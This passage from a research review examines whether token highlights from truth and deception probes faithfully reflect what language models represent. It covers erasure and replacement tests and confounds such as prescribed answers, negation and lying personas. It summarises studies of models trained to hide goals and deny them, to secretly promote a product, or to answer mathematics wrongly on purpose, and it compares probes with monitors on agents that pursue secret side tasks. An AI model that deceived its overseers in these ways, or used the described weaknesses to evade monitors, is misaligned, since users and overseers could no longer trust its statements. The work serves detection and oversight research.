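The comment with two insults is the most relevant case for highlights, because a long reply may likewise contain several false claims, and a probe may flag it because of any one of them. Removing one highlighted claim would then barely change the verdict, even though the highlight was correct. Carton and colleagues detect this redundancy by randomly dropping a growing share of the marked tokens and watching how fast each measure falls. The rationale contains the same evidence more than once if the remaining marked tokens still suffice for the prediction and the dropped tokens restore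 it when returned to the unmarked text. They found this pattern in movie reviews, short review snippets and personal attacks.

### Dropping positions from the pool

ERASER's classifiers take text as input, so researchers can remove a word only from that text. With a probe, they could either leave a token's activation out of the pooling or delete the word and rerun the language model. No published study has used either method to score highlights from truth or deception probes.

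Leaving activations out is cheap, but for a mean-pooled probe the result is a foregone conclusion. Suppose the probe's verdict v is the average of N token scores, and someone drops k tokens whose average score is s̄. The scores originally add up to Nv, and the dropped tokens account for ks̄ of that, so the new verdict is

v′ = (Nv − ks̄) / (N − k)

Subtracting this from v gives the fall:

v − v′ = k(s̄ − v) / (N − k)

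For a given k, only s̄ depends on which tokens are removed. The verdict therefore falls most when the k highest-scoring tokens are removed, and these are the tokens the highlight colours most strongly. If the removed tokens are random, s̄ equals v on average, so the expected fall is zero. The same holds for sufficiency, because keeping only the k highest-scoring tokens makes the verdict their average score, and no other k tokens have a higher average.

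With the invented scores for the London sentence, where N is 12 and v is −0.5, the results are:

| Positions dropped | New verdict | Fall | Expected fall for as many random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | −1.09 | 0.59 | 0 |
| London, is | −1.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| London, is, France | −1.39 | 0.89 | 0 |
| The six highest-scoring tokens | −1.58 | 1.08 | 0 |

Any list of unequal scores would beat the random baseline in this test, so a probe with random weights would pass as surely as one that detected every falsehood. The test only confirms that the software highlighted the tokens with the highest scores.

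The table uses the verdict before the sigmoid, where the arithmetic is exact, and always measures evidence for falsity. ERASER instead measures evidence for the predicted class. The mean-pooled probe classifies this sentence as true, so removing "London" would make it more confident in that prediction, and ERASER's rule would give a sensible highlight negative comprehensiveness.

Dropping positions from an attention probe is informative if the highlight shows the probe's attention weights. In the earlier three-token example, "France" had the largest weight, but leaving it out did not change the probe's verdict.

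### Deleting words from the text

Deleting a word and rerunning the model may change every later activation, so the old scores don't determine the new verdict. Removing a highlighted word therefore may not remove the evidence.

In the London sentence, however, the highlighted word comes last. Deleting it leaves the other eleven activations unchanged, so the new verdict is −1.09, the same as before, and the rerun adds no information. Many test sentences for truth probes end in the word that makes them true or false, and deleting that word is just as circular.

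A longer sentence avoids this. If the text continues with ", according to the guide", it gains five tokens. The new comma scores 4.0 and the four words after it score 0.5 each, so the 17 scores add up to zero and the verdict is 0. The numbers in the last column below are also invented.

| Token removed | Its score | Fall when its position leaves the pool | Fall when the word leaves the text |
|---|---|---|---|
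| London | 6.0 | 0.38 | 1.22 |
| The comma after "London" | 4.0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| France | 0.0 | 0 | 0.84 |
| A random token, on average | 0.0 | 0 | 0.15 |

Deleting "London" lowers the verdict by 1.22, compared with 0.15 for a random token, so its highlight easily passes the test. The scores of the next five tokens drop to −1.5 each, because those tokens had been carrying traces of the error. The comma has the second-brightest highlight in the sentence, but deleting it changes the verdict less than deleting a random token does, because "according" carries most of the same trace and its score rises from 0.5 to 3.5.

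"France" has almost no colour, but removing it leaves less for "London" to contradict, and the score of "London" drops from 6.0 to 1.0. The scores of "is" and the last five tokens also fall, by 8.5 in total. A reviewer who used the colours to judge which words matter would overlook "France" and waste time on the comma. The colour on the comma could still correctly show where the model's activations carry the error. Deletion tests which words the verdict depends on, so failing that test counts against a highlight only if someone reads the highlight as a guide to those words.

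Sometimes the words responsible for the probe's verdict lie outside the highlighted text, as in the deception pairs from Bajwa and Poesio, where only the instruction differs. Deleting "deceptive" from the instruction might change the verdict even if deleting the words reviewers see in the reply does not. An erasure test for deception probes should therefore also delete words from the instruction.

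A few experiments come close to this test. McKenzie and colleagues ran a deletion test on a single example when they removed "emergency" from a harmless question. *DePass* describes a larger experiment that uses a linear probe for untruthful activations. It compares two ways to choose which input tokens to mask, either by the probe's reading at each token or by tracing the probe's score back to the input. Both methods mask 30% of the misleading tokens. The experiment aims to find the tokens that contribute to the model's errors, so it concerns the model's answers rather than the probe's output.

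Sufficiency suits falsehood probes less well. If only "London" remains, the text makes no claim, so there is nothing false to detect. Even a perfect highlight on that one word would fail the test, while a highlight on "the capital of France is London" could pass. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, found that sufficiency reflects how much the surrounding context affects a prediction, and that it was unrelated to how well a classifier could learn to pick out the rationale tokens. So a probe may mark false words precisely and still score poorly on sufficiency.

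### Broken sentences

Removing a highlighted token can leave a sentence that no one would normally write, such as "The capital of France is, according to the guide". If the probe's verdict then changes, it may be because the evidence is gone or because the text is now strange.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be for images. Their classifier was about 77% accurate on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. Replacing a random 90% of each image's pixels with an average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information had therefore survived, but the original classifier could not use it.

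Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the parts an explanation marks as important from both the training and the test data, then retraining the classifier. Several popular explanation methods did no better than random choices under this test. But they acknowledge that the retrained classifier is no longer the one that produced the explanation, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of the evidence is gone. The procedure also has a persistent bias towards blurry explanations, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). This bias could favour a probe that highlights whole passages over one that highlights single words.

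Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) take a different view in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that when a trained classifier's confidence drops after tokens are removed, the removal clearly caused the drop, because only the input changed. But training never taught the classifier how to treat inputs with tokens removed, so its response depends on accidents such as its random starting weights, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect.

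Their solution is to include in the original training, alongside each full text, a copy with a random half or more of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average but made the classifiers far more robust to missing words. It also lowered comprehensiveness by up to 24 points, which suggests that a high comprehensiveness score on an ordinary classifier partly reflects how poorly it handles text with missing words.

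This solution would take little compute for probes, because a developer could retrain only the probe on damaged texts. If the developer then deployed the retrained probe, the test would apply to the probe that reviewers use, which avoids Hooker and colleagues' difficulty. The language model would still be reading broken sentences, but its training data probably included many of them.

How researchers remove a word can matter too. Hase and colleagues compared five methods on ordinarily trained classifiers. Replacing a word with a mask token or blocking attention to it disturbed the classifiers least, while cutting it out left accuracy up to about 5 points lower. Kamp and colleagues found little difference between cutting and masking on four small language models, so the choice may depend on the model. Blocking attention would be easy to apply to a probe. Later tokens could no longer attend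 to "London", and the probe would leave that word's position out when pooling.

### Replacing false words with true ones

A better remedy is to avoid broken text. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies models' explanations of their own answers, takes its altered inputs from natural data because artificial edits can produce implausible combinations. For a false sentence, the natural alternative is its true version, with "Paris" in place of "London".

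Replacement also helps with a more serious objection, which is that deleting "London" removes the falsehood along with the word. The verdict of any good detector should then fall, even that of a fact-checker with no access to activations. Someone with an atlas could choose "London" and beat the random baseline as easily as the probe's highlight does. A fall in the verdict shows that it depends on the word but not why, since several very different probes would produce the same fall.

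Take three invented probes that all give the original twelve-token sentence the same scores. One detects falsity, one finds where the answer goes, and one recognises the word "London". Each gives the final word 6.0 when it responds and −2.0 when it does not, and the other eleven scores stay the same throughout. The verdicts are:

| Edit | Detects falsity | Finds the answer | Recognises "London" |
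|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Delete "London" | −1.09 | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| Change "London" to "Paris" | −1.17 | −0.50 | −1.17 |
| Change "London" to "Madrid" | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.17 |
| Change "Seine" to "Thames" and "France" to "England" | −1.17 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Deleting the highlighted word does not distinguish these probes. Changing it to "Paris" identifies the probe that only locates the answer, because its score stays the same when the sentence becomes true. The probe that recognises "London" passes this test but fails the next one, where its score falls although the sentence is still false. The last edit makes the sentence true without changing the highlighted word, so the highlight on "London" should disappear if the probe detects falsity.

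Replacement works even when the false word comes last, because the model has to compute a new activation for "Paris" and the old scores do not determine its score. It requires someone to know the correct answer, which is easy for capitals but harder for an invented court case. It also doesn't rule out other explanations, because a probe that responded to any unlikely word would behave much like one that detects falsity. Both "London" and "Madrid" are surprising after "the capital of France is".

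Random tokens are too weak a baseline for these tests. A better one would be the same number of words chosen by a person, or by a classifier that sees only the text. If the probe and the baseline both pick "London", the test cannot distinguish a faithful highlight from a plausible one. The test is useful when the probe highlights a word that a reader would not have marked. If changing that word lowers the probe's score more than changing the reader's choice does, the highlight gives information about the probe that a merely plausible one would not.

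Hase and colleagues tried every possible set of words in inputs short enough to allow it, about ten tokens or fewer. On longer inputs, they compared explanation methods with a simple random search, which samples many sets of words and keeps the best. Random search had better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons. A highlight that beats a single random choice may therefore still be far from the best available, as in the example above, where "France" went uncoloured.

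### Good scores without better explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, found a way to raise comprehensiveness without improving any explanation. They added a second classifier that detects whether a text is complete, contains only the highlighted words, or is missing them. Complete texts go to the original classifier, so its predictions and explanations normally stay the same. For the other texts, the system reports zero confidence in the original prediction if the highlighted words are missing and full confidence if only those words are present.

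On movie reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4. Even the score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the manipulation. Hsia and colleagues conclude that these measures are not fit to guide research on explanations.

Something similar could happen by accident with a research probe, though nobody is likely to build such a system around one deliberately. A language model's activations probably differ clearly between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. If a probe happened to give ungrammatical sentences low scores, any deletion that broke the grammar would seem to remove evidence of falsity. Comparing against random deletions partly controls for this, because they break sentences too. But the comparison fails if deleting a highlighted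 noun damages the grammar more than deleting a random "the".

The trick depends on recognising edited texts, so replacing "London" with "Paris" should stop it from working, because the result is an ordinary sentence with nothing to mark it as a test. Researchers could check this by training a classifier to distinguish edited texts from unedited ones. If it does no better than chance, the probe is unlikely to be responding to the edit itself.

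### Criteria that rank the same explanations differently

Even with natural edits and a fair baseline, different measures can favour different highlights. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure called infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the numbers in an explanation and the changes that follow when someone alters the input, so lower scores are better.

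Their example is a model with four input features and a score of 20. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different importance to the features, and the two highest-ranked features serve as the rationale:

| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
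|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation ranks first on one measure, and much of this disagreement comes from redundancy. Features 3 and 4 can largely replace each other, so removing either one alone lowers the output by only 2 or 1, while removing both lowers it by 19. Infidelity doesn't capture this effect at all, because here it alters one feature at a time. A model that represents a falsehood both at "London" and at the next comma could produce the same pattern.

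Shanklin and colleagues hold that a faithful explanation always makes an accurate claim about the model, but that marking a set of words leaves the claim unspecified. The claim could be that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words are enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not conclude that two of the measures must be wrong. Whoever evaluates the explanation has to choose a reading and justify it by how people will use the explanation.

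The right measure for highlights depends on how a reviewer uses them. If the reviewer reads only the coloured passages, those passages need to be sufficient. If the reviewer treats uncoloured passages as safe, comprehensiveness matters more, because the verdict should no longer hold once the coloured words are removed. If the reviewer compares shades and treats a word twice as red as twice as important, the scores themselves matter, and infidelity is the relevant measure.

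Shanklin and colleagues also discuss loan refusals, for which lenders in the United States must give applicants the main reasons. In one of their examples, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. A common method splits this effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names two other factors worth 3 and 2.5. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would have lowered the score by the full 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice.

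The London sentence has the same structure, because "France" and "London" make it false only in combination. Changing either word could correct it, and the writer may have meant to describe England. A highlight on "London" alone would direct a reviewer to the right sentence but suggest only one of the two possible corrections.

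## Does the probe read falsity or something that accompanies it?

Deleting or replacing a highlighted word shows whether a probe's score depends on that word, but not what the score measures. If the probe direction tracks surprise, for example, the highlights show surprise even though they are labelled as falsity.

Reliance on keywords is the crudest version of this problem. Other confounds are things the model itself represents. When a model writes something false in an ordinary conversation, it has usually also departed from the answer it was supposed to give. A model instructed to deceive is also playing a persona. Its activations can represent the departure or the persona separately from falsity, and a probe can perform well by detecting either one.

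### Truth and the prescribed answer

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game that separates one of these confounds from the truth. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite value. Each trial also assigns new letters to the two values, such as K for 1 and L for 0, so no letter always stands for the same value.

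| | Ally, flag is 1 | Ally, flag is 0 | Rival, flag is 1 | Rival, flag is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On ally trials, the true value and the prescribed answer are the same. Training a probe on those trials to predict either one therefore uses the same examples and labels, and produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Neither more ally trials nor a high score on held-out ally trials would show which of the two the probe reads.

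On rival trials, the two interpretations make opposite predictions. Suppose the AUROC for the true value is A, meaning that trials with a true value of 1 win a share A of the comparisons. The prescribed answer is 0 on exactly those trials, so labelling by prescribed answer swaps the two sides of every comparison and turns the share into 1 − A. Counting ties as half, this gives

AUROC for the true value + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

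A truth probe with an AUROC far below 0.5 is therefore also a good probe for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game well until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. Probes trained on ally and rival trials together reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value could still be read from them. Someone who took the first probe for a truth probe could easily conclude that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, as well as labelled rival trials, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

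Because of aliasing, an ally-trained probe could either track truth or reverse on rival trials, and Jayabahu found both outcomes. One version of Llama-3.1-8B and a Mistral-7B model learned to give every rival the same value, yet their ally-trained probes still ranked rival trials mostly by truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In every reversing model that Jayabahu plots layer by layer, an ally-trained probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 at some earlier layer, and the reversal appeared only later. This is a reason to check for reversal in late-layer probes, such as the one Obeso and colleagues built for hallucinated entities.

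The prompt states the bit, so a perfect probe might only be reading a leftover copy of the prompt. Jayabahu also made models work out the bit, for instance by comparing the lengths of two queues under a rule that changed between trials. With a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. The near-total reversal did not recur here. In a repeat where Gemma lied on only 55% of rival trials, the ally-trained probe fell to 0.374.

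### From a reversed probe to a reversed heatmap

Jayabahu's main probes read one position, just before the model answers, and predict a binary value. The study did not test token highlights, which score every token of a text, so the heatmaps below are hypothetical.

Suppose a developer trains a falsehood probe only on conversations in which the model is supposed to answer correctly. In those conversations, a false word also departs from the answer the model is supposed to give, so the probe could track either. Later, someone instructs the model to mislead users about the capital of France.

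| Instruction | Word in the reply | Colour if the probe tracks falsity | Colour if it tracks departure from the prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correctly | London | Red | Red |
| Answer correctly | Paris | Pale | Pale |
| Mislead the user | London | Red | Pale |
| Mislead the user | Paris | Pale | Red |

The two probes agree whenever the model is supposed to answer correctly, and the developer's validation data contain only such cases. When the model is instructed to mislead, the probe that tracks departures from what the model is supposed to say doesn't highlight the lie. It would highlight "Paris" if the model gave the true answer instead.

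A second experiment shows that validating a probe on honest cases can reveal little about how it performs on other cases. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 different system prompts, trained an ally-only probe under one of them, and applied it unchanged to the other 14. Its AUROC on rival trials stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. New ally-only probes, one trained under each of those 14 prompts, ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Under one prompt, both the original probe and the new one were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the original had an AUROC of 0.986 and the new one 0.080.

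A developer who retrains a probe after every change of prompt could therefore see the colours flip and blame the model, even though the old probe would show nothing unusual in the same activations. Keeping one probe fixed does not fully solve the problem. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on the stated bit to the bit that Gemma had to work out, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes trained on that task reached 1.000. Showing the highlights from the fixed and retrained probes side by side would at least reveal where they disagree.

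### Negated statements

Negation caused a similar problem for earlier truth probes. As Jayabahu recounts, Bürger and colleagues showed in 2024 that a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes two things. One is a general truth direction, and the other changes sign with polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, give the formula behind this result:

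h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for a set of statements, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive one. True and false statements therefore differ along t_G + t_P when they are affirmative and along t_G − t_P when they are negated.

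Suppose, for illustration, that t_G and t_P are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 2. Someone with only affirmative examples would naturally use −(t_G + t_P) as the direction of a falsehood probe. False affirmative statements would then score 2 × (1 + 4) = 10 points higher than true ones, but false negated statements would score 6 points lower than true ones, since 2 × (1 − 4) = −6.

Such a probe could highlight "London" in the true statement "The capital of France is not London". The highlight would look sensible to a reader who missed the "not", because London is the wrong city. Training on affirmative and negated statements together lets a probe isolate t_G, much as training on both allies and rivals recovered the true value in Jayabahu's game.

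Even directions learned from both polarities differ in how robust they are. Long and colleagues trained probes on both polarities and tested them on sentences joined by "and" or "or" and on varied real-world claims. With Gemma-2-9B, the accuracy of a probe that modelled polarity explicitly was stable from layer 21 onwards, while that of ordinary logistic regression fluctuated between layers.

### Instructions to lie

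Long and colleagues mainly studied how instructions to lie affect a model's representations of truth. They asked models to judge factual statements as true or false after an honest, neutral or dishonest system prompt. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B answered 97% correctly with the honest prompt and 10% with the dishonest one. Probes applied to the last position before the answer predicted the instructed answer with all three prompts. Their accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

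From this, Long and colleagues infer that the model preserves the facts and that later layers change which word comes out, though they note that probes cannot prove this. The accuracies fit that account, but they also fit others. With the dishonest prompt, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of a good truth probe would predict it equally well. They trained a separate probe for each prompt, so high accuracy could come from a representation of the truth, of the coming answer, or of both. Applying the honest-prompt probe after the dishonest prompt, without retraining it, would be more informative. Its ranking would stay the same if it read the truth and reverse if it read the answer.

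The instruction to deceive also had a large effect on the model's activations. Long and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break each activation down into many features, only a few of them active at once. In Llama, the average features after the honest and dishonest prompts diverged sharply around layers 10 to 15, while those after the honest and neutral prompts stayed much closer. The shift also appeared on the varied real-world claims. A deception probe could therefore succeed by detecting the instruction to deceive, regardless of whether any particular word is false.

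### One statement under two personas

Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes read the same Llama model at layer 12, which is within that range. Their two heatmaps from October 2026 show one true statement under an honest persona and a deceptive one. Red marks tokens that score as more deceptive, and blue marks those that score as more honest.

The statement stops five words before its end, for example at "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", so under either persona it contains no false word for red to mark. Red in these maps instead reflects the persona or, on a more generous reading, an intention to finish the sentence falsely, which is what this kind of training aims to capture. Bajwa and Poesio also rescale the displayed values by their spread within the coloured text, so the same shade can represent different scores in the two maps.

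These heatmaps come from the mean-pooled probe in the earlier comparison. Its AUROC was 0.974 when the honest and deceptive replies were identical, but only 0.706 in role-play, where the lie was in the words. If the probe worked by locating false words, it should have done better in role-play. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the identical replies were easier because they resemble the training data, in which only the persona changes.

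Even when the replies are identical, the prompts still contain different cues. In the deceptive prompt for the T-shirt scenario, the assistant also badly needs a high reward and will get one by making the sale. A probe could respond to the mention of rewards and persuasion without connecting the shirt's material to the reply.

Jayabahu isolated this kind of trace in a control experiment with probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions. The experiment used inserted replies that give no value for the secret bit, so none could be a lie about it. The probes, which pooled activations over several tokens of each reply, still separated the two instructions.

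Labels based on instructions also depend on the model's obedience. Let d_H be how often a model lies under the honest instruction and d_D how often it lies under the deceptive one. If both instructions are equally common, Jayabahu shows that the label "told to deceive" matches actual lying in this share of cases:

[(1 − d_H) + d_D] / 2

If wrong answers count as lies, Long and colleagues' figures for simple affirmative statements imply that labels based on the instruction are 93% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B but only 52% accurate for Mistral-7B. Mistral still answered 92% of these statements correctly after the dishonest prompt. A deception probe trained on Mistral with such labels would learn to recognise the instruction, because the training data would contain hardly any lies.

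### One denial from models with different beliefs

A stronger test uses training to change what the model believes while keeping the visible text nearly the same. *Telling FIBS*, also from October 2026, does this as part of a larger study of knowing falsehoods, which depend on what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that a model believes something if the context contains clear evidence for it, if the model asserts it once researchers remove a pressure to say otherwise, or if the model had to learn it to do well in training. Their definition of a knowing falsehood deliberately leaves out intent and true but misleading statements.

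The FIBS dataset has 163,016 transcripts, mostly with falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the same transcript. In about three quarters of the transcripts, the user follows an honest or deceptive answer with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies yes or no. Either reply can be a lie, depending on the earlier answer, so a probe cannot predict the label from the final word alone.

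Hollinsworth and colleagues then took probes trained on FIBS and tested them on versions of Qwen3.6-27B further trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two of these models gave the shared denial described earlier, which was a lie from one and honest from the other. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning, which often spells out the lie. The probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials, with an AUROC of 0.995.

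The transcripts share a structure, though not necessarily every word, and the two models have different weights, so their activations may differ in ways unrelated to belief. Another test, by Hollinsworth and colleagues, avoids the difference in weights by using one model. They trained it to promote a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, only when the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. The model recommended Bird Labs on 158 of 159 questions about graphics processors from enterprise users and on none of 159 from free users. Its responses to both groups denied that it had such a goal.

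For enterprise users, these denials were lies, and the probe separated them from the model's honest denials of other models' goals with an AUROC of 0.997. At a threshold that flagged about 2% of the honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the lies. For free users, the denials were true, and the probe flagged only 2% of them.

This is better evidence than the persona heatmaps, because the two prompts differ only in the customer's tier, and neither "enterprise" nor "free" suggests deception. But a probe that read only the model's current belief should have an AUROC near 0.5 for free users, and this one had 0.745. Something else, perhaps the topic or a trace of the trained goal, raises the score when the question concerns Bird Labs.

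The AUROC was at least 0.90 for five of the eight models with hidden goals, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that secretly assumed the user's gender, and 0.63 for one trained to get mathematics questions wrong in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this last model may not believe it has the goal when someone simply asks about it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the transcript also contained an example of the model answering a mathematics question wrongly.

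That explanation is reasonable, and this model was also the hardest for a separate method of reading the activations. But it risks being circular, because researchers could excuse any miss by revising their view of what the model believes. The added example also puts evidence of the lie into the text, where a reader could find it without access to the activations.

### Why the result does not yet give a highlight

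These tests used what Hollinsworth and colleagues call the axial probe, their strongest on the hidden-goal denials by median AUROC. It takes activations from six layers at every token of the last question and reply. Four blocks then mix this information, each first across tokens and then across layers, and the probe computes its output from the final token. Unlike a mean-pooled linear probe, it has no token scores that add up to its output, so highlights can't be read directly from it.

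An average of simpler, linear probes, one for each of the six layers, did almost as well as the axial probe, with a median AUROC of 0.90 across the eight models compared with 0.91. This is encouraging for highlights because a linear probe can score any token. However, these linear probes read only the end of the transcript, after the researchers had added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and filled in an answer. The signal might be weak or absent in the denial itself and become strong only when the model processes that question.

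In one comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues applied single-layer linear probes to the last token of the denial on seven of the models, without the added question. At the four deeper layers, the median AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.86. So some of the signal is already present when the denial ends, although it could have come from the model's written reasoning, which was still in the context in this comparison.

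### What a text-only detector could do

Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, caution that a probe outperforming a text-reading monitor's verdict does not by itself reveal hidden knowledge. The probe may simply have had better training for the task. The text-only classifier proposed earlier, trained on the same labels as the probe, would make a fairer comparison. It also matters how much of the text this detector gets to see:

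| Test | What differs in the reply | What differs in the prompt | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statement under two personas | Nothing | The word "honest" or "deceptive" | 1.000 |
| T-shirt and similar scenarios | Nothing | The facts and the incentive | 0.974 |
| Two models denying the same goal | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | 0.995 |

A detector that saw only the reply would be at chance on the persona and T-shirt tests, so the probe looks impressive by comparison. A detector that also saw the prompt could solve the persona test by finding one word. In the test that uses denials from two models, even the whole transcript would help a detector little, so this test is the best of the three for showing that activations contain information about the model's own belief.

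Even so, Hollinsworth and colleagues could also detect these lies without access to activations. They asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to an admission and a denial. The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, about the same as the axial probe's 0.908. Much of what the probe detected was therefore also available from the model's output probabilities, though not from the text of its reply.

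The study's comparison with text-reading monitors is less controlled. The agents in it sometimes pursued a secret second task while working for a user. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two test environments, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions. The gap was wider at low false-alarm rates. For one agent in the second environment, when 1% of innocent steps were flagged, a probe caught 73% of the steps after the secret task began, while Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 35%.

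However, the probes were trained on FIBS, while the monitors were only prompted. The monitors also were not given the system prompt that assigned the secret task, but traces of it may reach the activations. Steps before the secret task began counted as innocent, which partly guards against a probe that only detects the assignment. Fine-tuning a text monitor on FIBS and giving it the system prompt would show how much of the probes' remaining advantage comes from the activations.

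The Bird Labs model offers a more direct test for highlights. Researchers could insert the same denial after the enterprise prompt and after the free prompt, score every token of it with the same linear probe, and subtract one set of scores from the other. The wording of the denial could not explain any remaining difference, but the word "enterprise" in the prompt could, so researchers should repeat the procedure on the original Qwen model, which has no hidden goal. If only the Bird Labs model's scores differed between prompts, the differences would show where in the denial the probe detects a trace of the trained goal. Showing that this trace represents falsity would require a further comparison with honest statements about the same goal.

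## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe could detect falsity from a part of the activations that has no effect on what the model does next. Similarly, a thermometer on a computer's case can show how hard the machine is working, but the computer doesn't use that heat to calculate anything. Good detection results show only that the information is present. To find out whether a model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

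### Deleting a direction

The simplest change removes whatever the probe reads. Let ŵ be the probe direction scaled to length 1. Researchers replace an activation h with

h′ = h − (ŵ·h)ŵ

and let the model continue from there, which they call projecting the direction out. Afterwards ŵ·h′ is zero, so the probe gives every token the same score and its highlight becomes one flat colour. If the model's answers change, researchers often conclude that the model needed what the probe was reading. If they stay the same, the usual conclusion is that it did not.

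Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the information usually survives the deletion. In Jiang's example, both coordinates of an activation record the same binary property y, so h = (y, y). Let y be 1 for a false statement and 0 for a true one, and suppose the probe reads only the first coordinate. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. The model's answers collapse if the rest of the model relies on the first coordinate, and don't change if it relies on the second. The activation still records whether the statement is false in both cases, so neither outcome shows whether the model could work without that information.

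Jiang trained small models on tasks such as parity, where the model reads a string of zeros and ones and tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. After Jiang deleted one direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On a task about how deeply brackets are nested, deleting a direction lowered one model's accuracy by close to a third, although a refitted probe still read the depth as well as before.

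A more thorough method is iterative nullspace projection. Researchers train a probe, project out its direction, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing. If u₁, …, u_k are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span everything removed, the result is

h′ = h − (u₁·h)u₁ − … − (u_k·h)u_k

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, combined this erasure with a test of behaviour. They removed grammatical and other linguistic properties from the final activations of BERT and measured how well it still predicted words. Erasing hundreds of directions does damage whatever they encode, so they also removed equally many random ones. The table shows three of their six properties:

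| Property erased | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction before | After erasure | After random erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could tell where phrases start, but BERT predicted words just as well after that information was erased. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property hurt BERT's predictions, although six cases are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. BERT could see the words it was predicting in this test. When the words were hidden, erasing phrase starts lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, so it may use that information slightly.

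Erasure can also remove properties that correlate with the target. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the erased labels back to the model and retraining its last step. Word prediction recovered fully when part of speech had been erased, but only to 73.8% for grammatical dependencies, so erasing dependencies had also removed other information. A falsity probe would need the same check, because surprise, topic and persona can accompany falsity.

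Jiang applied the iterative method to two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on parity. Deleting single directions had shown no clear effect, but this was misleading. Erasing 256 directions reduced relative accuracy (accuracy above chance) by 0.71 in Pythia and 0.89 in Mamba, while erasing random sets of 256 directions reduced it by less than 0.03. Complete erasure might have reduced accuracy further, since probes could often still read some of the parity afterwards. In one run of a smaller Mamba model, however, erasing 23 directions removed all linearly readable parity without reducing accuracy, so that model did not need it at that layer.

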